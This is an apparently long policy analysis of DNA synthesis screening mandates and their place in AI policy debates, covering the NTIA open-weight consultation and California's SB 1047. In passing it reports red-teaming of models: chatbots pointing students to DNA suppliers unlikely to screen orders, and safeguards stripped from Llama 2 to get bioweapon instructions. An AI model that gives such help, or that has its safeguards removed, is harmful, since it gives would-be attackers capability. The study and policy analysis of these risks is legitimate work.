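Opponents of a mandate have argued that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective, according to Quartz, which cites *The Wall Street Journal* and does not name them. The industry does lack an agreed answer. RAND found that each IGSC member keeps its own database of sequences to flag and handles matches in its own way. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* recounts that an IGSC working group also had to contend with ambiguous definitions of risk when it tried to build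 a common test for screening software. Definitions also affect research. Officials kept SARS off the select agent list because listing it could have impeded public health work.

Supporters reply that this ambiguity already burdens companies and customers. Nearly all the providers and scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed on the point named uncertainty over what counts as "good enough" screening as the biggest cost of screening. At least some of the interviewees had already spoken out for legislation, so the interviews are a poor guide to what sceptical companies think. Supporters also assume that regulators would write a clear definition. A vague legal duty would leave companies just as uncertain and expose them to fines if they guessed wrong.

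Academic researchers also complained to Hovde and colleagues that they cannot predict which orders a supplier will flag or what paperwork will satisfy it, and that sorting this out delays their work. A mandate could make suppliers more cautious. RAND expects a mandate to reduce orders placed in the EU by 0.6 percent because of higher prices, regulatory burden and research moving abroad. Hovde and colleagues suggest that the government share its list of laboratories registered to handle select agents, so that suppliers could clear those laboratories in advance. That would help established laboratories more than hobbyists and independent scientists, who have no institution to vouch for them.

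The opponents Quartz mentions also worry about small providers. A small firm has fewer orders over which to spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff, and a large firm may see that as an advantage. Twist describes itself in *Guiding Principles and Business Ethics* as "active in writing the biosecurity playbook". This role is useful to Twist because its competitors will have to follow the playbook.

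Hovde and colleagues think this kind of regulatory capture unlikely. Four large companies already control much of the bulk market, mainly because they manufacture at scale, and smaller ones tend to specialise in long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a minor expense. Start-ups often work closely with their customers and could satisfy a regulator with light documentation. This argument is persuasive for the specialists but less so for a small company that sells ordinary DNA on price, which would have to pay someone to review the matches even if it used free software. RAND estimated that a mandate would have the largest net benefits, but also found that the results of any policy would depend partly on keeping the administrative burden on small firms low. Ansa's support suggests that newer providers can see a benefit too, though Ansa already screens and would have less to change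 than a small firm that does not.

A DNA company can examine each order before it ships, but the owner of a benchtop synthesizer may print a sequence long after buying the machine. To screen those sequences, the manufacturer would have to build screening into the machine or keep some connection to it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warned that a new generation of these machines might reach the market with no guidance or norms to prevent misuse. The Senate bill would cover the manufacturers, but their views on a mandate remain unclear. The DNA companies' endorsements should not count as theirs, because manufacturers would take on duties that mail-order suppliers do not have.

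Supporters of binding rules now cite foreign competition, which was an argument against such rules in the 2000s. A rule limited to American manufacturers would send customers abroad, but the Senate bill would apply to anyone selling to customers in the United States, so a Chinese supplier would have to screen or give up American sales. Hovde and colleagues report that only one Chinese company had attested to the federal framework by January 2026, and researchers told them that American laboratories were sending more of their cheap bulk orders to China. The rule would work only if the government could inspect foreign sellers or stop their parcels, and it would not cover sales between other countries. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many providers, particularly in poorer countries, operate under no mandate.

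### The companies that sell screening

Screening vendors support a mandate without such reservations. Battelle, Aclid and RTX BBN sell screening services commercially, and some vendors will run the whole process for a DNA company. Hovde and colleagues count the growth of this business as one benefit of a mandate. Researchers developing new screening tools told them that uncertainty over future rules made it harder to raise money, and that a legal requirement would give investors a reason to fund the tools.

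Kevin Flyangolts, Aclid's chief executive, signed the June letter, and this commercial interest is a reason to discount his opinion on how much screening the law should require. It is a weaker reason to discount his support for having a law at all, because Twist and Ansa, which would pay for the screening, also want one.

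## How the argument entered AI policy, 2023 to early 2024

On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei warned a Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help many more people carry out a large biological attack. He asked for binding rules on AI models but did not mention DNA orders, which DNA companies had been arguing about how to screen for more than a decade. Over the next eight months, defenders of open-weight models answered such warnings in several ways, but few called for action on materials.

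### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. He told senators that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that could not be found on Google or in textbooks, and that this helped keep the public safe. AI systems at the time could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that systems would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He only outlined the findings and offered senators a private briefing, so outsiders could not check how much the chatbots had added to what a determined person could already learn.

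Amodei's first recommendation was to "secure the AI supply chain", by which he meant the supply chain for AI itself, from the machines that make advanced chips to the trained models on companies' servers. When Senator Josh Hawley raised the point, Amodei said he had in mind "certain bottlenecks in the production of AI systems", according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The recommendation is easy to mistake for a call to control laboratory materials. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he wanted better supply-chain security and testing of AI tools to reduce the biological threat.

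He wanted developers to be required to test new models for safety during training and before release, with misuse of biology among the top priorities. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. He also agreed with senators that companies should have to report failures and that there should be a way to recall a model that proved dangerous. He took no position on a screening mandate, but endorsed one three years later by signing the June letter.

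These rules would have bound Anthropic, but they would have been harder on open-weight developers, because Amodei listed "uncontrolled release" alongside theft as a way for models to reach bad actors. He thought the open models published so far posed limited risks, but he worried about the next few years and urged senators to challenge advocates of open release to show how safeguards could survive it. Another witness, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared releasing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets. The law does control enriched uranium, but no witness asked for similar control of DNA in spoken testimony.

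### Screening as a partner to model rules

Biosecurity researchers had already connected chatbots to DNA screening. In June 2023 Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues described an exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Among other things, the chatbots named DNA companies unlikely to screen orders. The researchers recommended that outsiders test models before release, that developers remove dangerous material from training data, and that all DNA providers screen orders in a way others could verify.

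President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also combined the two kinds of safeguard. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and it ordered the work that produced the 2024 screening framework for federally funded buyers. Both proposals are examples of layered control, and the classroom exercise gives a reason to prefer that approach, since a chatbot that can direct buyers to careless suppliers weakens the control on materials as well as spreading knowledge.

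### What defenders of open models said

Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by November 2023 people had repeatedly cited AI-assisted bioweapons as a reason for caution about open models. Semafor compared the dispute to one from the 1990s, when Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to outlaw publishing bomb recipes on the internet. Then, too, supporters of restrictions considered the instructions dangerous, while opponents objected to censoring information that was already public.

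Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had argued in a June essay, before Amodei testified, that creating a bioweapon was already a crime, so the authorities should focus on preventing and prosecuting such crimes and use AI for defence. This is the regulate-use argument. In July Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued for regulating applications of AI instead of the development of models. In October Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, accused large technology companies of stoking fears of extinction to avoid competing with open source. None of these arguments depends on whether anyone screens DNA orders.

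Meta's leaders addressed the biological question more directly. At a closed Senate forum on September 13, 2023, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said his group had cheaply stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 and obtained instructions for making a biological weapon. According to press accounts, Mark Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet. Six days later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued before the Senate Intelligence Committee for the free exchange of code and trained models, as recorded in NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*.

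LeCun went further in a March 2024 podcast interview. He said studies had found that chatbots did not help someone who already had a search engine and a library, and that building a weapon was far harder than getting instructions for one. He did not call for controls on the materials needed to build a weapon.

It is unclear whether any of these men asked for controls on DNA elsewhere in this period. It is also unclear what positions Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and the research group EleutherAI took as organisations, though people from both helped write the most careful version of the argument.

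### The marginal-risk framework

According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues published a policy brief in December 2023 that urged people to judge open models by their marginal risk. Two months later, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this into a six-step procedure and used it to score earlier studies of misuse. For biology, they chose a 2023 paper by Anjali Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues on whether releasing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic pathogens.

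| Step | What an analyst must set out | How Kapoor and colleagues scored the biology paper |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Threat** | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | Clear: untrained individuals obtaining or making a pandemic pathogen |
| **2. Existing risk** | How great the danger is without open models | Missing |
| **3. Existing defences** | What already stands in the attacker's way, and how well it works | Partial: mentions scarce expertise and existing immunity, but omits controls on buying raw materials or benchtop synthesizers |
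| **4. Marginal risk** | What open models add | Missing: no comparison with the internet, and no evidence that closed models' safeguards hold |
| **5. Ease of defence** | Whether new or stronger defences could deal with the added risk | Missing: proposes liability and insurance without evidence that they would work |
| **6. Uncertainty** | Which assumptions the result depends on | Missing |

How much risk a model adds depends on other defences, such as screening by DNA suppliers. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 would-be attackers could write a workable plan using the internet, and that an open model raises the number to 20. If suppliers stop nine in ten of them, one more attacker gets through because of the model. If suppliers stop only half, five more do. An advocate of open models who wants to show that the marginal risk is small therefore has a strong reason to want screening to work.

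Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was too thin to show whether the biological risk was low. Six of the seven studies they scored were incomplete, though they stressed that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong. They worked through all six steps of their framework for only two kinds of misuse. They found that open models at the time added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but considerable risk in the making of sexual images of people without their consent. The second finding was unwelcome to open-weight developers, which is some evidence that the framework was not designed to clear them.

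Some of the 25 authors had a stake in the answer, including staff of Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and GitHub, who wrote in a personal capacity. The two lead authors, however, were at Princeton and Stanford. Aviya Skowron, one of the EleutherAI authors, later signed the June letter.

A footnote in the paper suggests that access to information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack, and that stronger interventions might lie "downstream", meaning at a later stage than the model. It cites a November 2023 article in *Foreign Policy* by the biosecurity researcher Steph Batalis. It is unclear who first used this point against rules on models, but the footnote and the remark about procurement controls are early examples of open-model advocates pointing to materials as the place to act.

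They advised governments to fund independent research, and to consider measures such as "hardening downstream attack surfaces" only once the uncertainty had fallen and if the added risk proved significant. Screening DNA orders would fit that description, but they did not name it. They also warned that open-weight developers would find it hard, if not impossible, to meet duties that made them responsible for what others do with a model.

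Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that releasing model weights cannot be undone. This weakens the case for waiting for evidence, because if research later found a large risk, a rule on models could cover only future releases. A duty to screen materials could still take effect after a release, which is a real argument for acting on materials early. But the paper applied much the same test to both kinds of intervention and asked for better evidence before either.

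The choice of baseline causes another problem. If analysts compare each new open model with the one before it, each release may add only a little risk while the total over several years is large. The paper does not specify a baseline, and it acknowledges that its framework cannot weigh benefits against risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of. The framework helps show what people disagree about, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable while the evidence is missing.

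### The RAND and OpenAI experiments

Two experiments published in January 2024 tried to make the missing comparison with the internet. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a red-team exercise for RAND, in which researchers played the attackers. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the exercise had 15 groups of three people, each told to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Every group could use the internet, and in each scenario two groups also had chatbots, each a different one.

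RAND reported that the chatbots "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. None of the plans was viable, with or without AI, according to the extracts in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*. The result is somewhat more credible because RAND had no obvious reason to want it. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had raised concerns about AI and biology before the Senate in March 2023. But there were so few groups that differences in skill between them could easily have hidden a modest effect, and the researchers acknowledged that their method was sensitive to who was in each group.

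Six days after RAND announced its results, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the rest to use GPT-4 as well. The biologists given GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage from the initial idea to the release of a weapon, and graders marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

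On a ten-point scale, average accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher with access to GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 higher for the students. Completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 higher. Participants with GPT-4 finished no faster. None of the differences was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. But each arm had only about 25 people, and OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects, so it might have missed a small real benefit.

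Kapoor and colleagues cited the RAND and OpenAI experiments as finding that chatbots did not significantly increase access to the necessary information. But OpenAI said that its unrestricted model may have helped experts and that future systems might help attackers considerably more. It also noted that participants had found dangerous material online more easily than it expected. That finding supports Zuckerberg's reply to Harris. Walsh thought RAND went too far in concluding that chatbots do not increase the risk of an attack, because it had tested only planning.

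Neither experiment measured whether anyone could make a weapon. OpenAI pointed out that information alone is not enough to make one, and its participants never had to place an order or handle a sample. The results therefore could not show whether materials, laboratory skill or something else would have stopped them. The results also apply only to the models of the time, which developers have long since surpassed. Later evidence on AI assistance is more relevant to Amodei's forecast.

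### From an obstacle to a policy

The claim that "knowledge is not the bottleneck" can mean that the knowledge is already public, as Zuckerberg suggested. If so, a model that repeats it adds little danger, but attackers also face one fewer barrier, which makes the remaining barriers more important. Anyone who offers the claim as reassurance needs to say which of those barriers will stop an attack.

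The argument can also mean that building the weapon is the hard part, as LeCun argued. If attackers mostly fail for lack of laboratory skill, controlling DNA orders may do little to stop the few who have it. A model that could coach a novice through laboratory work would then be dangerous even if every fact it used were public. This version of the argument is a reason to test models for that ability. It supports controlling materials only if they are also hard to get, or could be made so.

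Screening of DNA orders was still voluntary in early 2024, and anyone who argues that materials are hard to get has to account for that. Their argument is a materials-first position only if they also call for screening to be compulsory. Otherwise it is an argument against regulating models that would leave DNA sales as they were.

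## What open-weight advocates told the US government in March 2024

In the spring of 2024 open-weight advocates had a formal chance to call for compulsory screening. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models and send him recommendations. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises presidents on telecommunications and the internet. Meta and the model-sharing site Hugging Face both told the NTIA that policy should focus on how people use AI. Neither asked for controls on DNA orders or any other material.

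### What the consultation could have led to

NTIA published its questions in February. In April, it announced that it had received 332 written comments, which would inform its report to the president (NTIA, 2024).

The order had defined these models as general ones that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its first example of such a task was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anyone answering the consultation therefore knew that weapons were part of the subject.

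NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published in July, lists the restrictions the government could impose. It could prohibit developers from releasing some weights, control their export, license the firms that receive them, or make developers release a model in stages. It could also require websites to keep restricted weights off their platforms. Any of these might have stopped Meta from releasing its next model as freely as Llama 2, and the website requirement would have applied directly to Hugging Face.

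NTIA's questions, which Meta reproduced in its reply, covered the definition of openness, the risks and benefits of open models compared with closed ones, technical safeguards, business and legal issues, and governance. None mentioned DNA or laboratory supplies. But NTIA did ask how people might use open weights to threaten public health, among other things, and it invited comments on any other issues or "adjacent technological advancements" it should consider. Anyone who thought DNA orders were the right place to stop a biological attack could have said so in response to at least those two questions.

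### Meta's filing

In a 48-page filing, Meta first recommended that the government minimise restrictions on open models. When NTIA asked how to make policy that would stay useful as the technology changed, Meta replied that measures should "not fossilize in hard law obligations based on technology itself". They should instead address uses and divide responsibility among everyone who handles a model, with a focus on end use. Elsewhere, Meta advised against hard law "at this time". It also thought it premature to require particular safety tests before experts agreed on how to measure the risks.

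Meta argued for regulating how AI is used, with some qualifications. It accepted that all developers should have the same minimum privacy obligations, and it supported federal legislation based on common standards, partly to avoid different rules in different states. It mainly objected to rules triggered by the release of a model's weights or by the amount of computing used to train it.

A focus on end use adds little where weapons are concerned. Making a biological weapon was already a crime. Meta's licence for Llama 2 also prohibited using the model to plan activities that could kill or injure people, but somebody preparing a mass killing is unlikely to respect a software licence. Meta proposed dividing responsibility among the original developer, the businesses that adapt or deploy the model, and the end user. Its proposal did not include the companies that sell DNA or equipment to the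 end user.

In the filing, Meta discussed weapons mainly as something to test for. It listed them among the harms that needed standard evaluations, along with defamation, election interference and several others. It reported testing whether Llama 2 could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. For future models, it had brought in outside specialists, with particular emphasis on chemical and biological risks. The filing doesn't include the test results. Bringing in specialists suggests that Meta thought the danger could be real, whatever its view of proposals to regulate it.

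NTIA also asked which risks were the most severe. Meta answered that the worst outcome would be for the United States to restrict open models while other countries kept developing them. It named models from Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and an institute in the United Arab Emirates as competition, and warned that developers around the world would build on foreign models that might not reflect American values. The argument has merit, since a rule that binds only American companies does not remove foreign weights from the internet. But NTIA had asked about the risks of releasing weights, and Meta answered with a risk of restricting them, which was also the outcome that would have hurt its business most.

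Meta came closest to the materials-first position in a passage about phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords or install malicious software. Meta argued that criminals do not need a language model to write such emails, and that the harm occurs only when somebody opens one and acts on it. It wrote that "the most effective solutions are not on the content-generation side" and recommended stronger login systems, which work however the attacker produced the email. It also thought language models could help detect phishing.

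The same reasoning applies to biology. If an attacker can find the instructions without a model, and the instructions are harmless until someone obtains the DNA, then a check on DNA orders is the equivalent of a stronger login system. Meta did not make this comparison, although it would have supported the case against restricting weights. The people drafting the filing may not have thought of it, or Meta may have wanted to discuss biological attacks no more than it had to.

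NTIA asked whether a developer could regain control of weights after releasing them, and Meta conceded in its filing that it knew of no method that a determined and capable opponent could not defeat. It therefore relied on assessing models before release, and pointed out that it had sometimes decided against releasing one. For example, it gave only a small group of researchers access to Audiobox, an audio model that people might have used to impersonate others' voices. But Meta wanted to make those decisions itself, and the strictness of a voluntary assessment depends on the company conducting it.

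Meta also pointed NTIA to a technology trade association's earlier objections to making cloud computing companies verify who their customers are. This is poor evidence of Meta's view of DNA screening, even though customer checks are half of that screening. The objections concerned computer rental, and a company can oppose identity checks there while supporting them for people who order pathogen genes.

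### Hugging Face's filing

A limit on weights would have affected Hugging Face even more directly, because its business is hosting other people's models. In its 20-page filing, the company ranked sexual images made without the subject's consent as "the most serious and pressing risk factor" of new models. It said that the most worrying models were much smaller than the proposed thresholds for regulation, and that someone with moderate resources could train one from scratch. It concluded that policy "should target use cases", with guidelines for all models regardless of how their developers release them.

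The ranking matched what Kapoor and colleagues had found a month earlier using their marginal-risk framework. A company may rank harms that are already occurring above predicted ones without avoiding the subject of weapons. But the ranking helps explain why screening of DNA orders did not come up, since such screening has nothing to do with intimate images.

Hugging Face also said that open weights are more dangerous than a closed model behind an online service only if the attacker needs to retrain the model in ways the service does not allow, software can reliably recognise harmful output, and the service's safeguards withstand simple tricks. If software cannot tell harmful output from harmless, the developer of a closed model has little advantage because it doesn't know what to block.

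Biology does not fit these conditions well. A student and an attacker may ask the same question about growing a virus, so a filter will often block the wrong person or neither. But a closed developer can judge an account by all the questions sent from it over several weeks. The filing's analysis mostly concerns single outputs and understates this advantage.

Hugging Face would accept more regulation than Meta would, judging by the last third of its filing, which covers NTIA's questions on governance. It suggested starting with voluntary reports on which tests developers had run, but thought some disclosure should be mandatory beyond a basic threshold. It wanted transparency requirements for all commercial products, and suggested extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits, for models with very many users or heavy computing needs. It also wanted the government to put one organisation in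 charge of standards and requirements, and thought NIST was well placed to do this.

These would be light rules on models, so Hugging Face cannot be counted as opposing all regulation of models. The rules would also suit its business, because they would not restrict the release of weights and developers of open models already tend to publish much of the required information.

People who want to adapt a model for harm need examples to train it on, so Hugging Face described limiting access to such data as another layer of protection. It mentioned nuclear devices as a high-risk topic that developers should watch for in their training data, and added that in high-risk settings "existing controls on information flow should apply". These measures all concern information, and the filing contains no request for controls on physical materials.

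### No requests in two filings

Neither Meta nor Hugging Face asked for DNA screening or any other control on materials, whether binding or voluntary.

| | Meta | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| **Government limits on releasing weights** | Opposes them | Proposes none; prefers choices by developers and hosting sites |
| **Regulate use** | Yes, with a focus on end use | Yes, by use case |
| **Binding duties on developers that it accepts** | Minimum privacy obligations | Some mandatory disclosure; transparency for commercial products |
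| **Gravest risk named** | American restrictions on open models | Sexual images made without consent |
| **Place of weapons** | A category for testing | Passing mentions of nuclear devices and biosecurity |
| **DNA screening or another materials control** | No request | No request |
| **Binding materials control** | No request | No request |

The Meta and Hugging Face filings are only two of 332, too few to show what open-weight advocates in general wanted. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Mozilla, EleutherAI and the software trade body SIIA also commented, and IBM, Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz and the free-market think tanks may have. The count includes none of these, and some of them may have asked for screening. The two filings are still informative, because few companies had more to lose from a limit on weights. If pointing to DNA sellers had been the open-weight side's standard way of deflecting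 regulation by March 2024, these filings would be among the most likely to contain that argument.

NTIA quoted many of the other commenters in the notes to its report, mostly on other points. Databricks, a data company, wanted open weights allowed even for the most capable models. GitHub, the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, thought the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. Microsoft and Mozilla asked NTIA to consider marginal risk, and so did Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, academics who had helped develop the idea. These remarks show how widely commenters had adopted the marginal-risk test within weeks of its publication, but not what they thought about DNA orders.

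OpenAI, whose leading models were closed, told NTIA that it had disrupted state-linked groups using ChatGPT in cyber operations. It could do this partly because the groups had to go through its servers. NTIA noted that the example also supports the opposing argument, since the groups had chosen a closed model when open ones were available.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security offers a contrast because it is a biosecurity institute with no model to sell. Like Meta, it accepted the marginal-risk test, but it applied the test to a biological example. Evo is an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. According to the comment that NTIA quotes, within a month of Evo's release somebody had retrained it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Scientists use these viruses in gene therapy, so the work may have been benign. The center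 argued that a developer who leaves a dangerous ability out of an open model cannot be sure it stays out.

That argument is about model weights, and it came from the center where Gigi Gronvall worked. Gronvall had backed a screening mandate in California, but it is unclear whether the center asked NTIA for a screening mandate.

The two companies' silence on DNA screening may have an innocent explanation. Biden's order had dealt with screening in a separate part, and the White House was already writing the framework for federally funded buyers that it issued in April. A company answering NTIA might reasonably have thought that the government was already handling the issue. Meta even asked for funding for the government's work under the order, which in principle included screening, though the only body it singled out was the AI Safety Institute. This explains why a filing might not describe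 a screening policy in detail. It is a less convincing reason for omitting the subject altogether, since the companies could have used the coming framework to argue that the government could deal with biological risk without restricting weights.

Both companies had also cited scientists who wanted safeguards on DNA synthesis. Meta quoted a March 2024 statement by more than 100 biologists on the value of open scientific software. The signatories also promised to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. Hugging Face gave protein design as an example of a field where openness and security can support each other, and cited an article in *Science* by the biochemist David Baker and George Church. Baker and Church wanted records of all gene synthesis kept in repositories, for use only in emergencies. Church had proposed licences for DNA synthesis machines in 2004.

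Each company cited its source's point about openness and left out the point about DNA. This is weak evidence of bad faith, because companies choose quotations that help their case. But it makes it less plausible that the idea of acting on materials was too obscure for them to have come across. Scientists who worked with AI had already defended open tools while also asking for safeguards at the point of synthesis.

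In March 2024, Meta made the regulate-use argument, not the materials-first one. It took no position on a screening mandate in its NTIA filing. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, signed the June 2026 letter as an individual, but he did not join the company until 2025, so his signature is not evidence of its position in March 2024.

### What NTIA recommended

NTIA considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and leaving open models alone or actively promoting them. In July 2024 it chose monitoring. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and it recommended that the government not limit the release of weights at that time. It said officials should instead collect evidence about risks, decide in advance how much risk would justify action, and be ready to act when a model exceeded that level.

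NTIA judged that no model then available, open or closed, gave a would-be weapon maker more help than public sources did. It relied heavily on the RAND exercise, which was small and tested only planning. It also thought that knowing how to design a weapon might not be the hardest part, because making the pathogen or chemical also takes expertise and equipment. Future models might help more, especially if developers trained them on specialised data or they became better at reasoning through many steps.

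Meta got what it wanted on weights, but not on everything else. NTIA wanted the government to compel audits and disclosures where appropriate, and to set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers release the weights. Some of the burden would have fallen on closed developers. Open models tend to gain the abilities of the best closed ones after a delay, so NTIA wanted audits of advanced closed models as an early warning of what anyone could soon download.

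NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". Stability AI, a developer of open models, told the agency it had fallen from about 28 months to between eight and ten. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at around a year and a half. On either estimate, officials would have had little time to notice a dangerous ability in a closed model, agree on a response and bring it into force before the ability appeared in an open one. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. This seriously weakens a plan that depends on monitoring, because nobody can recall weights after their release.

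### Materials in the NTIA report

NTIA discussed controls on materials as something the government might need in future. It wrote that the most effective way to reduce a risk would in many cases be downstream of the weights. It said that where open models help people create dangerous physical objects, "restrictions on physical materials may be warranted". It also suggested that officials track how easily people can get materials that they could combine with AI to create a threat. It did not recommend a law requiring DNA companies to screen.

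The fullest treatment is in an appendix, where NTIA gave an example of how an agency might decide what to do. The agency would first ask how much training a person needs to make a particular weapon with AI's help, and then where that person can get the materials. The answers determine which cell of a grid applies, and each cell lists options the agency should consider. In the version below, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, "materials" means restricting access to specific materials, and "retraining" means security controls on customers who retrain a closed model on data such as biological data.

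| Where someone can get the materials | Average person | Hobbyist or specialised bachelor's degree | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Local shop or internet search** | Models, materials or retraining | Models, materials or retraining | Models, materials or retraining | Materials or retraining |
| **Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions** | Models, materials or retraining | Models, materials or retraining | Models or materials | Materials |
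| **Specialist supplier, light regulation** | Models, materials or retraining | Models, materials or retraining | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| **Specialist supplier, heavy regulation** | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Restricting materials and restricting models each appear in 11 of the 16 cells in NTIA's grid. An agency could choose either option in nine cells, so NTIA treated the two as alternatives across much of the grid.

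Synthetic DNA in 2024 fits best in the second row of the grid, since specialist companies sold it and no general law required them to screen. If AI helped only people with doctorates to make a weapon from it, the agency would act on materials alone under the grid, which is close to the materials-first position. If AI helped people with master's degrees, the agency could act on models or materials.

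A law can move a material down the grid. NTIA's example of light regulation was tracking purchases, and its example of heavy regulation was licensing buyers and sellers. A screening mandate with record-keeping would probably fall between them, while Church's 2004 proposal was nearer the heavy end. The agency would not need to take further action on people with doctorates under light regulation, or on people with master's degrees either if regulation were heavy.

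For hobbyists and average people, however, the only option left in the bottom row is to restrict models. NTIA did not explain the individual cells, but it told evaluators to check whether a model could find ways to use more easily available materials. Such a model might help an amateur avoid licensed suppliers, even though strict licensing should keep materials away from amateurs in particular. On this view, controls on materials can replace controls on models only while making a weapon takes considerable training, and the case for relying on material controls weakens as AI improves.

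The grid is an illustration and is weak evidence. NTIA warned that it was not proposing specific measures or thresholds, and that agencies with the relevant expertise should make those decisions. The grid also leaves out the burden each measure would impose, which a full comparison would have to weigh. Restricting a class of models affects everyone who uses them for any purpose, whereas a check on DNA orders affects a much smaller group of buyers.

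NTIA also left timing out of the grid, which presents the options as if an agency could choose any of them at any time. A limit on weights would have to come before their release, within NTIA's lead time, but a duty to screen could come afterward.

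## The fight over California's SB 1047, 2024

While NTIA was gathering comments on open-weight models, California's legislature was considering a binding rule for the largest models, open and closed. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and its list of harms began with mass-casualty weapons. Anyone who thought screening DNA orders was a better way to stop a biological attack had good reason to say so. Wiener challenged two of his most prominent critics, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the start-up investor Y Combinator, to suggest another way to reduce the danger.

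### What the bill required

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered a retrained version of such a model if the retraining took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. No publicly released model had reached the main threshold when Wiener (2024) answered the two investors on July 1.

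The bill's duties all concerned "critical harms". The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties. The others included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model carried out with little human supervision, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill excluded harm if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which was a version of the marginal-risk test. Other covered models did not count as "elsewhere", so a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

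SB 1047 would have required developers to secure a covered model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write and publish a safety plan before training it. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep the results, and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

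The bill would also have required anyone renting out enough computing power to train a covered model to record who the customer was and what they wanted it for, and to keep those records for seven years. DNA providers do much the same when they screen customers, but the bill imposed no requirements on them.

The attorney general could have sued a developer for up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model with a computing cost of $200 million, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million, plus damages. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

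### How the bill changed

Much of the published criticism concerned earlier, stricter drafts. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* attacked a "limited duty exemption" that its signatories thought would require developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. By early August the bill instead required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. Company officers would still have had to certify their assessments under penalty of perjury, and a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen them.

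An Assembly committee weakened the bill again in mid-August. TechYes reported that the committee replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care" and the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. Anthropic (2024) noted in an August 21 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that the committee had also abolished the division and reduced the state's power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for many of these changes and judged the result to be about halfway between the original bill and its own suggestions. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate gave final approval the next day.

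### The case for regulating misuse

Many of the bill's critics wanted the law to apply to people who misuse models rather than to developers. Andrew Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that safety depends on the application, and that a motor manufacturer held liable for the bomb would either close or make motors too weak to be useful. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, also warned that liability for other people's products would stop developers from building the technology.

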